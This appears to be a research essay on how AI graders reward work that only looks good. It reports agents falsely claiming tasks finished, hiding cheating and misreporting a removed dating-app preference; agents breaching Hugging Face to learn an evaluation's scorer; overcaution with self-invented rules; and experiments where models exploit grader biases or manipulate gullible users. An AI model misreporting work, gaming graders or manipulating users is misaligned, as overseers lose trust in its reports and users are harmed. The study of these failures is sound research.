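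Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, got error messages, and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines. In a third project, he had a model merge several approaches to raising a score, and it didn't point out that one of them scored well by blatantly cheating. He spent time refining the merged version before he discovered this. A careful reader could have found the problem in the model's summary, but nothing drew attention to it.

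Greenblatt says that unfinished work often came with a long list of everything the model had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks. The list wasn't very informative but strongly implied that the work was complete. The generic answer to the teacher also had every visible part of good feedback, but she could have seen how little it offered by reading it, while Greenblatt had to inspect the code.

He also used other instances of the model as reviewers, so his account is relevant to agent graders in use as well as in training. Reviewers helped on fairly simple cases, especially when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. On harder ones, a misleading report sometimes convinced them that a project had succeeded, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact type of cheating involved. Some agents also answered a reviewer's criticism by falsely claiming to be short of time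 or by calling the missing part future work, and reviewers often accepted the excuse.

A reviewer's rating could therefore be a poor guide to progress. Runs that cheated and exaggerated accomplished less but looked better, so best-of-n sampling would favour them. Greenblatt believes he saw more cheating when he used methods of this kind, though the tasks may partly explain it. He also noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the system doing the work had already used periodic reviews to choose its next steps. He suspects that the work had become fitted to one review process, and that a slightly different process then missed the same problems.

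Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a model's tendency to make its work appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of learned tendencies and does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He writes that he hasn't seen these models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. However, he also reports that when a safeguard required agents to state that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, some said so falsely.

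Greenblatt suspects the cause was reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where graders gave higher scores to work that left out the parts most likely to fail visibly and didn't mention the omission. A grader that relies on the agent's report could easily make this mistake, as the small model did when it passed a failed airline booking. But Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's training data or graders, and nobody has shown that this happened in the training of either model.

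Some of the behaviour has other possible causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can process at once. It may have learned to finish before that limit because a training run might cut it off there and count the task as failed. Opus 4.6 has five times as much context and left tasks badly unfinished less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the larger context. In other cases, he can't tell whether a model hid a flaw or failed to see that it mattered.

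This is also one expert's experience with unusual work. Greenblatt often gave the models very difficult tasks that a program couldn't check, and let them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects such problems to be much less common in ordinary programming with frequent human contact. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of cases, but he doesn't know how far that applies elsewhere. He saw more cheating with Opus 4.6 than with 4.5, but he started giving the models harder tasks at about the same time, so his experience doesn't show which model is worse.

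### Later models, up to December 2026

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to useful work. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated by then. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as his were for Opus 4.6, so a model that did all his old projects honestly would not settle either forecast. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree.

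Anthropic's own tests suggest improvement. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model), lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi interprets that model's system card as showing better honesty, especially in agentic work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* reported the best scores of any model so far on its automated audit of Claude's behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. The company had added longer tasks and impossible ones to its tests, which brings them closer to Greenblatt's conditions, but it acknowledges that the tests still have limits.

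He had anticipated such results and doubted that they would settle the matter. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also been favourable, but he had found both models much worse in his own work than the cards led him to expect. He had not used Mythos Preview, but guessed that it would be somewhat better behaved, though not hugely so. When given impossible tasks and told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

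A model may also behave differently in an audit if it treats the situation as a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, released in November, during audits, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how this changes behaviour, so readers can't tell how much, or even in which direction, to adjust the audit scores.

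Outside evaluations have not filled the gap. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested Opus 5.5 before its release but concentrated on whether the model could accelerate AI research (METR, 2026). METR states in its summary that it does not try to assess alignment.

Some reported weaknesses of newer models are the kind Greenblatt expected to last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR's view that Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks. It also quotes the model's system card on an exercise with expert biology teams, in which the model was poorly calibrated about novelty and cited literature of only shallow relevance. A biologist might take such work for an original idea with good references until they read the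 references. These reports suggest that progress has been faster where someone can check the result, although the weaknesses they describe are not the same as claiming to have finished a task.

Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, recounts that within a week of Opus 5's release, people were saying that it buried answers in explanation and created more review work than it saved. In late November, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their projects. One, who makes pixel-art models, said that a model Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with a Google model produced clean ones after 4,000. "Tests passed, it all looked good from my side," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026).

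The most detailed complaint came from Keeper, a matchmaking company. By its account, a manager told Claude in October to keep all of the members' stated preferences about looks unless they made matching less accurate, and Claude agreed. Agents working under Claude later removed preferences about skin tone, even though a reviewing agent had said that a human should decide. Claude reported the change as a fix. On 19 November it drafted a message telling the manager that every preference was included, and eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks left. The code change lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author.

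If Keeper's account is right, a model released five months after Greenblatt's post still gave a misleading report of its work, and other agents again failed to prevent the harm. But the evidence has obvious weaknesses. Keeper's chief executive began by asking a competing model to look for sabotage by Claude, and that model also summarised the logs he published. The pixel-art developer compared only two projects. Kenh14's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too firmly to rules it made up during a long task, and said this also happens with Opus 5.5 and in the company's internal work.

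Excessive caution could explain why Keeper's preferences disappeared, but it doesn't explain why Claude told the manager they were still there. Anthropic also said other AI agents can detect such errors. That is probably true of an agent told to look for them, as Keeper's was, but Greenblatt's reviewers were much less reliable without such instructions.

By December 2026, the evidence pointed to improvement on what Anthropic measures but was inconclusive about work like Greenblatt's. Nobody appears to have given newer models equally demanding projects, checked the results independently of the models' own reports, and published the comparison.

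### When users notice

People could dislike the GPT-4o update after a single conversation. Some testers felt uneasy before the release, and OpenAI acted within days of it. The goblins became tiresome only through repetition, and OpenAI took about four months from its first count to retire the personality. Greenblatt could be satisfied with a report until he checked the work behind it. At Keeper, the removal of the preferences went undiscovered for about five weeks, during which the reports would have given the manager no reason to complain.

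A grader would need different information to detect each fault. It could recognise flattery in a single answer if it were told to look for it. To notice the goblins, it would need to compare many answers, most of them harmless when read alone. To find unfinished work, it would have to run the program or open the files, since the agent's report may be misleading. Immediate user feedback has the same limits and could easily have been favourable in all three cases, including the flattering update, which did well in its A/B test.

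The delay matters for training too, because developers may start training the next model before they have found the cause of a fault in the current one, as happened with GPT-5.5. The delay also affects which faults become known. Greenblatt is an expert who inspects code and writes about what he finds, but someone who can't judge the work, or who used an assistant because they had no time, would probably accept the assistant's report and never complain.

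## Does the model acquire habits, or does it learn to pursue the grader's approval?

Suppose training has rewarded an assistant for ending its feedback with a next step, and it now does this for everyone, including a user who can't stop crying. It may simply have acquired a habit. Or it may have learned that a grader scores its answers, and written what it thought the grader would reward. A developer can't tell which happened by reading the answers, because the text would be the same.

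A habit persists where it no longer earns higher scores, as ChatGPT's creature metaphors did in conversations without the Nerdy personality, while a model that pursues approval adapts to whatever it thinks a grader is checking. If such a model learned that graders now penalise needless advice, it would stop suggesting budgets to grieving shopkeepers, even without further training. If it concluded that nobody would grade an answer, it might put less effort into it.

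Whether a model has acquired habits or pursues approval affects how far developers can trust their tests. A habit should show up in an audit about as often as in ordinary use, so developers can find it and train it away. A model that pursues approval will tend to do well in an audit whatever it does elsewhere, and training it on the failures found in one audit may only teach it what the next will check. But such a model is easier to redirect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that this would probably take very little new training data, because the model mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward. If the model trusted its developers, a written description of the new criteria might be enough.

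### Measuring the effect of beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models whose goal is approval and models that seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model that marks every difficult test to be skipped is hacking its reward but may be doing so out of habit, while a reward-seeking model may behave impeccably if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

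Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentions a grader. In one test, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't closely match what it then does. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt isn't a reliable test either, because the model may suspect the statement is false.

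Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treat some claim as true. For example, the documents might imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary for-loops. If the model then wrote more comprehensions, that wouldn't prove it was seeking reward. It might have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or it might write them more often because the documents mentioned them so much.

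To exclude these explanations, the method sets the grader against another authority:

1. Choose two features that exclude each other, such as comprehensions and for-loops.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the user, prefers for-loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

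The result is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G_f$ means that, according to the documents, the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers $\neg f$. The invented figures below show how often three models might use comprehensions.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, user prefers loops | Grader prefers loops, user prefers comprehensions | Grader gap |
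|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of using comprehensions | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Follows the user | 25% | 70% | −45 |
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 |

The model with the habit uses comprehensions equally often whatever the documents say, so its gap is zero. If researchers had trained only the first copy, this model would have looked like the most reward-seeking of the three. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model has a habit, though, because the documents may have failed to change its beliefs, or the model may give the two authorities equal weight.

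### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The authorities other than the grader were the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. On three matters of coding style, the checkpoints often followed the grader even when, according to the documents, users or developers wanted the opposite. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over training. When two of the other authorities conflicted in the documents, the gap between them stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

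Training therefore doesn't seem to have made the model more responsive to authorities in general. But the flat gaps could also arise if every checkpoint favoured the grader equally and later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The grader gap would then grow, while a gap between the user and the regulation that began near zero would stay there. This would still leave unexplained why the model favoured the grader in the first place.

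A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The documents now described tasks that an agent could complete only by violating a constraint. In one version, the grader rewarded agents that secretly violated it, while OpenAI's leadership wanted agents to admit failure. The other version swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, and had it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. In another test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

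In both tests, the difference between the two copies was small for an early checkpoint and large for a late one, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A developer who tested it only while it believed graders reward honesty would overestimate its honesty. The released o3 may behave differently, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The 33-point gap suggests that the ordinary gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. The other model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had acquired a weaker tendency to hack.

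In a stricter check, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy favoured. But each copy had learned to please its authority across many situations. A weaker tendency that arose as a side effect of ordinary training could be harder to detect.

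### A model that knows its grader's faults

Another way to test for pursuit is to see whether a model exploits faults in its grader that training never rewarded it for exploiting. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model for this purpose from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 biases and trained the model on synthetic documents that described reward models as having them. In these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor.

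They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on examples and then with a reward that simulated a reward model with those biases. They kept the other five for testing, including a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. They removed from the examples any conversation in which one of the five could have applied, and the simulated reward ignored those five. A model that had learned only habits should put chocolate in recipes, as it was trained to do, but have no reason to exploit the five untrained biases.

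Marks and colleagues measured the share of suitable answers in which the model exploited a bias, such as the share of its recipes that contained chocolate. After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the biases about as rarely as the original Haiku. After the later training, it exploited both the 47 biases and the five much more often. When they left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model exploited the biases far less. Its behaviour on the five therefore seems to have depended on what it had read about reward models.

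The researchers also tested biases that the model could not have encountered in training. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, even where the blocks serve no purpose. They then asked about a different article, such as one on solar panels, and the trained model sometimes put its answer in a code block. To check that the model wasn't simply following any preference it read about, the researchers also used articles that attributed such preferences to mathematicians, academic reviewers or other parties. During training, the model became more likely to follow preferences attributed to reward models than those attributed to the others.

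*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, again holding out five biases, and got a more mixed result. Its main method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This made the model exploit the held-out biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers made the model exploit the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before.

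They suggest that imperfect filtering may explain this. Suppose a held-out bias is adding an extra stanza to poems, and a few ordinary poems slip through the filter. Supervised fine-tuning on those poems teaches the model to leave the stanza out. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so a pair in which neither poem has the stanza teaches nothing about it. If this explanation is right, a small flaw in the data determined whether the model learned a general tendency or a set of habits.

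The Llama model showed little sign of adapting to biases that it had read about only in a news article. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much more often each model followed reward models than other parties. Over training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points for Haiku but only slightly for Llama, whose confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama had apparently learned to exploit the faults described in its training documents, but not reliably to exploit new ones. It therefore falls somewhere between a model with fixed habits and one that adapts to anything it learns about its grader.

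Neither experiment shows that ordinary training produces such a model. The documents stated the grader's faults. To produce high-scoring answers for the replication, the researchers also told the model to maximise its reward model's score and had it start by planning how to exploit the biases. They trained only on the final answers, but the model had written those answers in deliberate pursuit of a high score. A model trained on web text may still know about its grader's faults, because its training data probably includes papers about graders that give higher scores to long answers or heavy formatting.

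Marks and colleagues also found that outsiders have difficulty telling habits from pursuit of the grader's approval. They asked four teams to investigate the Haiku model without telling them how it had been trained to behave. The three teams with access to its training data worked out its objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and identified less than 15% of the related behaviours. It noticed many oddities but couldn't rule out that developers had trained the model to produce each oddity separately. The model had been trained to conceal its objective, which made the task harder, but a developer's customers normally have no more access than the fourth team did.

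### Adapting to the person who gives the score

A model can also adapt to differences between the people who judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users described personal problems such as drug use or violent anger. Most rated sound advice highly, but a small share of "gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model also received notes on each user's history, which contained clues about the user's character.

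Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful answers and behave normally with the rest. Williams and colleagues gave it two nearly identical conversations with a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him his staff and family were to blame and he should assert his dominance.

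A model can learn to target gameable users even when they are rare. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone earns two, and one that tells the users apart and responds accordingly earns all 100. Targeting raises average approval only slightly, but it raises approval from none to full in conversations with the two gameable users, and the model learns how to treat them from those conversations.

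In further experiments, half the users were gameable. The model could also learn to identify them from subtler clues in a user's first message or from the user's next reply, although it sometimes had slightly more trouble telling users apart. The clues could be arbitrary character traits. The harm was also easy to miss, because with 2% gameable users the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

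This adaptation doesn't necessarily mean that the model is pursuing approval. Training repeatedly rewarded harmful encouragement when the notes contained certain clues, so the model could have acquired a habit that those clues trigger. To test which is true, researchers could give the trained model a note saying that a gullible user had started to reward candid answers. A model that pursued approval would become candid with him, while one with a triggered habit would keep flattering him. When Williams and colleagues let their models reason privately before answering, some of the reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but more often it was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. These justifications fit habit at least as well as planning.

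The result applies less directly to agent graders. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the particular annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. It may also not know which agent grader will score it. But if a developer uses the same grader for millions of answers, the model doesn't have to identify it, because exploiting a weakness in that grader raises the score in nearly every conversation.

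### The case for habits

Some of the clearest examples of models pursuing a grader's approval come from tasks with an obvious score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They could hardly have got through an unfamiliar company's systems by fixed habit.

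If models behaved like that everywhere, they would be almost useless. When a programmer asked how to organise a large piece of software, the model would search for an answer key instead of giving advice. Yet many people use current models for such work every day, and some regular users report that they almost never see cheating. They do see tics and shortcuts that don't adapt. A user can tell a model that a certain phrase is irritating, get a perceptive explanation of why, and find the phrase in the next answer. The unfinished work that Greenblatt described also persisted despite his efforts to prevent it.

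Models may pursue a score mainly when a task looks graded, which would reconcile these observations. Typical signs would be a clearly defined goal, a number that goes up, and automatic instructions to continue until the agent passes. In an ordinary conversation, the same model would mostly follow its habits, some useful and some annoying. Developers could test this by giving a model the same writing task twice, once with a running score from a grader and once with the grader's rubric presented as a description of what the user wants. If this account is right, the version with the score should produce more text that satisfies the rubric without serving the user. Informal trials point that way, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

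Højmark and colleagues' results on coding tasks and honesty tests don't contradict this account, since such tasks probably look graded to a model. The grader gap may rise only on tasks like these. Repeating the measurement in casual conversation, with tact or candour as the feature, would show whether the gap also rises for the kind of behaviour the teacher depends on.

There are good reasons to doubt the case for habits, however. Graded tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while ordinary use tends to involve short exchanges with a person who corrects mistakes. These differences could explain why the model behaves differently, even if it doesn't recognise when it is being graded. One user left an agent working through several hundred tests and came back to a report of success. The agent had disabled some tests as impossible and written the expected answers to others directly into the program.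 That was a real project, though a long list of tests to pass also looks much like a graded task.

Good conduct in ordinary work is also weak evidence that a model isn't pursuing the grader's approval. Developers probably train models on realistic conversations too, with graders that check many qualities. If a model can't guess which qualities a grader will check, the easiest way to get a high score is to do the work well. A model that pursued approval would then give the programmer sound advice, just as a helpful one would. It might also cheat only when honest methods had failed, so people who set manageable tasks would rarely see it cheat.

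Persistent tics have a similar weakness as evidence of habit. When a user complains about a phrase, the model learns that this user dislikes it, but not that the grader does. If the grader in training checked for a style and ignored users' complaints, a model pursuing that grader's approval would keep the style, just as a model acting from habit would. A tic that persists after a complaint is evidence that the model isn't pursuing the approval of the user, or of a grader that notices whether users are satisfied. To test more generally whether a model pursues the grader's approval, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader, as the contrastive method does.

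A model can also produce work that only looks good without having learned a trick or pursuing approval. Redwood Research notes that a model may lack useful methods for the parts of a task that are hard to check, because training gave it no feedback on them. It may also make little effort there, whereas a model that pursued approval would usually try to guess how someone might check the work. To tell lack of skill from lack of effort, a developer could tell an agent that a reviewer will inspect a part of the work that reviewers normally skip. If that part improves, the agent could already do it better but had not tried. If it doesn't, the agent probably lacked the skill, and a stricter grader would not help much until training had taught that skill.

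The difference between having a habit and pursuing approval may also be one of degree. If a model is trained with more varied graders, a habit that works with all of them has to depend on more of the context. "Add a next step" might become "add a next step unless the user is upset", and then something like "do what this sort of grader seems to reward". The Llama model generalised to held-out biases but hardly to new ones, which suggests that intermediate cases exist.

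### Should developers build agents that pursue evaluations?

Reward-seeking was a side effect in the experiments on o3, but some proposals for aligning AI would deliberately create something like it. The developer would build a very good grader, then an agent whose goal is to find plans that the grader rates highly.

Critics object that such an agent would not care about the thing the grader is supposed to measure. Suppose the grader estimates how well advice will serve the teacher. The agent wants a high estimate, which it can get by giving good advice or by exploiting an error in the grader, and it has no reason to prefer the good advice. A more capable agent can find more of these errors, so the grader would have to be right about every plan the agent could think of. An agent that directly valued the teacher's welfare might also misjudge a plan, but it would have no reason to look for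 plans it would misjudge. If it discovered that it tended to overrate cheerful plans, it would try to correct for that.

This objection is about what the agent pursues. It doesn't rule out training with graders, since that could produce a habit, a direct concern for users, or pursuit of the reward itself.

The usual reply is that developers would have to rely on the same imperfect judgements to instil the direct value. If softened warnings like the one to the man with epilepsy often passed during training, the agent might come to value mentioning dangers instead of making sure that people understand them. A capable agent would pursue this slightly wrong value just as effectively, choosing plans that were excellent by its own standard and bad for users. The developer would see much the same outcome as before. On this view, a grader doesn't need to be perfect, only free of errors that the agent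 can find.

Critics answer that an agent built to pursue evaluations has an extra way to fail, because even if training gives it the intended goal, the grader may be wrong. They also think that small flaws do less damage in a value than in a grader. A doctor with a slightly mistaken idea of a good life can still be good for patients, but an agent searching for flaws in a grader may need only one to exploit. Defenders doubt that an extra source of error settles the matter, because its importance depends on the size of each error. They also see an advantage in the grader, which developers can change without retraining the agent if they change their minds about what they want.

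The experiments bear mainly on how these goals arise. The o3 results suggest that a model can come to pursue its grader's approval without being designed to, so the critics' objection may apply even to systems whose developers hoped to instil direct values. The Llama replication gives the reply some support, since instilling one general objective worked with DPO, though it failed with supervised fine-tuning, possibly because of a leaky filter. Neither result shows whether a flawed value does less harm than a flawed grader. To find out, researchers would need to train two equally capable agents on the same imperfect judgements, one that valued the outcome and one that valued the score, let both search hard for plans, and have independent judges assess the plans they chose.

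## Is behaviour that only looks good more common than outright bias?

Superficially good behaviour and outright bias can both raise a model's score without serving users. Superficially good behaviour has the visible marks of quality that the grader rewards, but users judge it worse once they use it or think it over. Outright bias consistently favours something identifiable, such as a political party, a product or the grader's own model family. The medical rubric experiments, the best-documented case of harm from an agent grader, produced superficially good behaviour, so one might conjecture that agent graders produce it more often than outright bias. Nobody appears to have compared how often the two occur, so the conjecture rests on arguments and on evidence gathered for other purposes.

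### A slanted answer and an empty one

A tenant writes that her city will vote next month on a cap on rent increases. She asks what she should know before she votes. A model might answer:

> Landlords have gotten their way for years. A cap would let families stay in their homes and give tenants some security at last. The argument that it would reduce the supply of housing comes mostly from people who profit from high rents.

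Or it might answer:

> Rent control is a complex issue, and thoughtful people disagree about it. Supporters point to important benefits. However, critics have raised serious concerns, and much depends on the details. It's worth looking at a range of perspectives before you decide.

The slanted answer dismisses the main objection to the rent cap. The hedged answer treats both sides equally but tells her nothing she didn't already know. A useful answer might explain that caps help tenants who stay where they are but can lead owners to rent out fewer homes, and suggest that she check whether the proposal exempts new buildings.

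A statistician would call any systematic error a bias. If a grader overrates both answers, it is biased in this sense both times, so the conjecture needs a narrower distinction. Imagine a mirror image of the slanted answer, equally one-sided but on the landlords' side. Let $e$ be the grader's error (score minus quality) on an answer and $e'$ its error on the mirror image. Then:

$$e = \frac{e + e'}{2} + \frac{e - e'}{2}$$

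Suppose a slanted answer and its mirror image, which takes the other side, are both worth 0.4, but the grader gives them 0.8 and 0.5. The errors are 0.4 and 0.1. Their average, 0.25, is the shared error, which doesn't depend on which side the answer takes. Half their difference, 0.15, is the grader's lean. A hedged answer is roughly its own mirror image, so if it is worth 0.2 and scores 0.8, the whole error of 0.6 is shared.

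### Why empty answers could be more common

A developer can detect bias without knowing how good either answer is by using a swap test, which means changing the party, product or model name in a prompt or an answer and checking whether the result changes. The two slanted answers are equally good, so the 0.3 difference in their scores must come from the grader. The same test would miss the error in the hedged answer's score, because the grader overrates both versions equally. Only users, or some other independent estimate of quality, could reveal that error. Developers who rely on swap tests will therefore tend to find bias and train it away, but fail to detect empty answers.

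Empty habits also have more chances to earn reward than a party lean does. Almost any answer can be warm, mention two sides or end with a next step, so a grader that favours these features can reward them on nearly every prompt. A party lean can raise the score only when politics comes up. Suppose that happens on 2% of prompts. If training slanted every political answer, 2% of all answers would be slanted, while an empty habit found in 10% of answers would be five times as common. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a lean can still develop on political prompts even if they are rare. Among political answers alone, the slant in this example would be ten times as common as the habit, assuming the habit is as frequent there as elsewhere.

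Developers may also approve of empty answers because they look for the same signs as the grader. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as model judges. A second AI grader may also miss these answers. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judge whether an article supported a summary of it. The two models agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, which he takes as a sign that they rely on similar features. However, a second grader would miss a political lean just as easily if all the graders shared it.

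Behaviour that only looks good can become extreme when the score counts only visible marks of quality. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a score that counted citations, legal jargon and length. The share of outputs that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The answers the trained model did give were right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but there were only about 35 of them. The experiment is only loosely comparable to training with an agent grader, because the score came from a formula designed to reward these marks. The model also had to put its answer at the end, within a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so the longer text may simply have pushed the answer past the limit. An agent grader can have a similar flaw by accident, because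 a rubric with missing or vague criteria lets a poor answer earn full reward (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*).

### Graders have leanings of their own

The models that developers use as graders often show a political lean in their own writing. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found mostly left-leaning views in the policy recommendations of every chat model it examined, although another language model classified those views. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics.

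A model that writes with a slant won't necessarily grade with one. *PoliticsBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence about grading. Three judges with different leanings (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) placed three control answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left and negative numbers mean right. On average, they gave the left-leaning answer 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges may have misplaced the centre, or the supposedly balanced answer may have leaned left. The result also doesn't show that training with these judges would make a model lean left. If a developer rewarded answers that the judges scored at zero, training would push the model to the right of the balanced answer.

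The political leans measured in models may be partly an effect of the test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found the usual left lean in six models, then varied who seemed to be asking. The models moved towards a conservative Republican's views about eight times as far as they moved in the other direction. The paper concludes that models adjust their answers to suit whoever seems to be asking, including a presumed auditor. A model that already leans left has less room to move further left, which could explain part of the difference.

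A grader's preference for its own model family is easier to measure, but a simple comparison can mislead. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four older open families judge answers from all four. The Yi judge looked impartial because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, about what it gave the others. But the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%. When different judges were compared on the same answers in this way, every family favoured its own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also found text from their own family more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so much of the apparent bias may be a preference for familiar wording.

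Judges can still favour their own answers when they grade with a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met in its own answers, compared with answers from unrelated model families. On HealthBench, the ratio was clearly above 1 for six of the twelve judges and clearly below 1 for four. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.54, and overrated its own total score by about four points. Self-preference was stronger on communication criteria than on accuracy criteria, which suggests it could also affect grades for tact. The study treated the majority vote of five of the judges as the correct grade, so that grade may share some of their errors.

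Other studies have found conflicting results on whether AI judges favour their own answers or their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for a judge's own family in any of three model families, and *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern in a test of child safety. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families slightly favoured their own family, while the Qwen judge was slightly harder on its own.

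Even if a grader does favour one model family, this may do little harm in training. In GRPO, a fixed bonus for one family cancels out, because every answer in a group comes from the same model. A preference for the more familiar-sounding answers within a group would not cancel out, and could slowly teach the model the grader's style. The bonus matters more when developers compare different models or choose fine-tuning examples from several of them.

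### Leans that are hard to see

The argument from swap tests holds only if developers run the right ones. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for political bias by comparing how models treat matched topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For example, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. Each answer may seem defensible on its own, and the bias shows only when someone compares them.

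In the study's tests, a judge compared the tone and framing of each pair of answers, and a score of 100% would mean no asymmetry. Seven frontier models scored between 25.2% and 47.4%. Swap tests of political bias were already well known by then, so developers won't necessarily remove a political lean just because it's easy to test for. But some prompts were deliberately provocative ("Don't hold back!"), and some pairs, such as Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, aren't close equivalents, so a model could reasonably treat them differently. The study also doesn't show whether graders caused the asymmetry.

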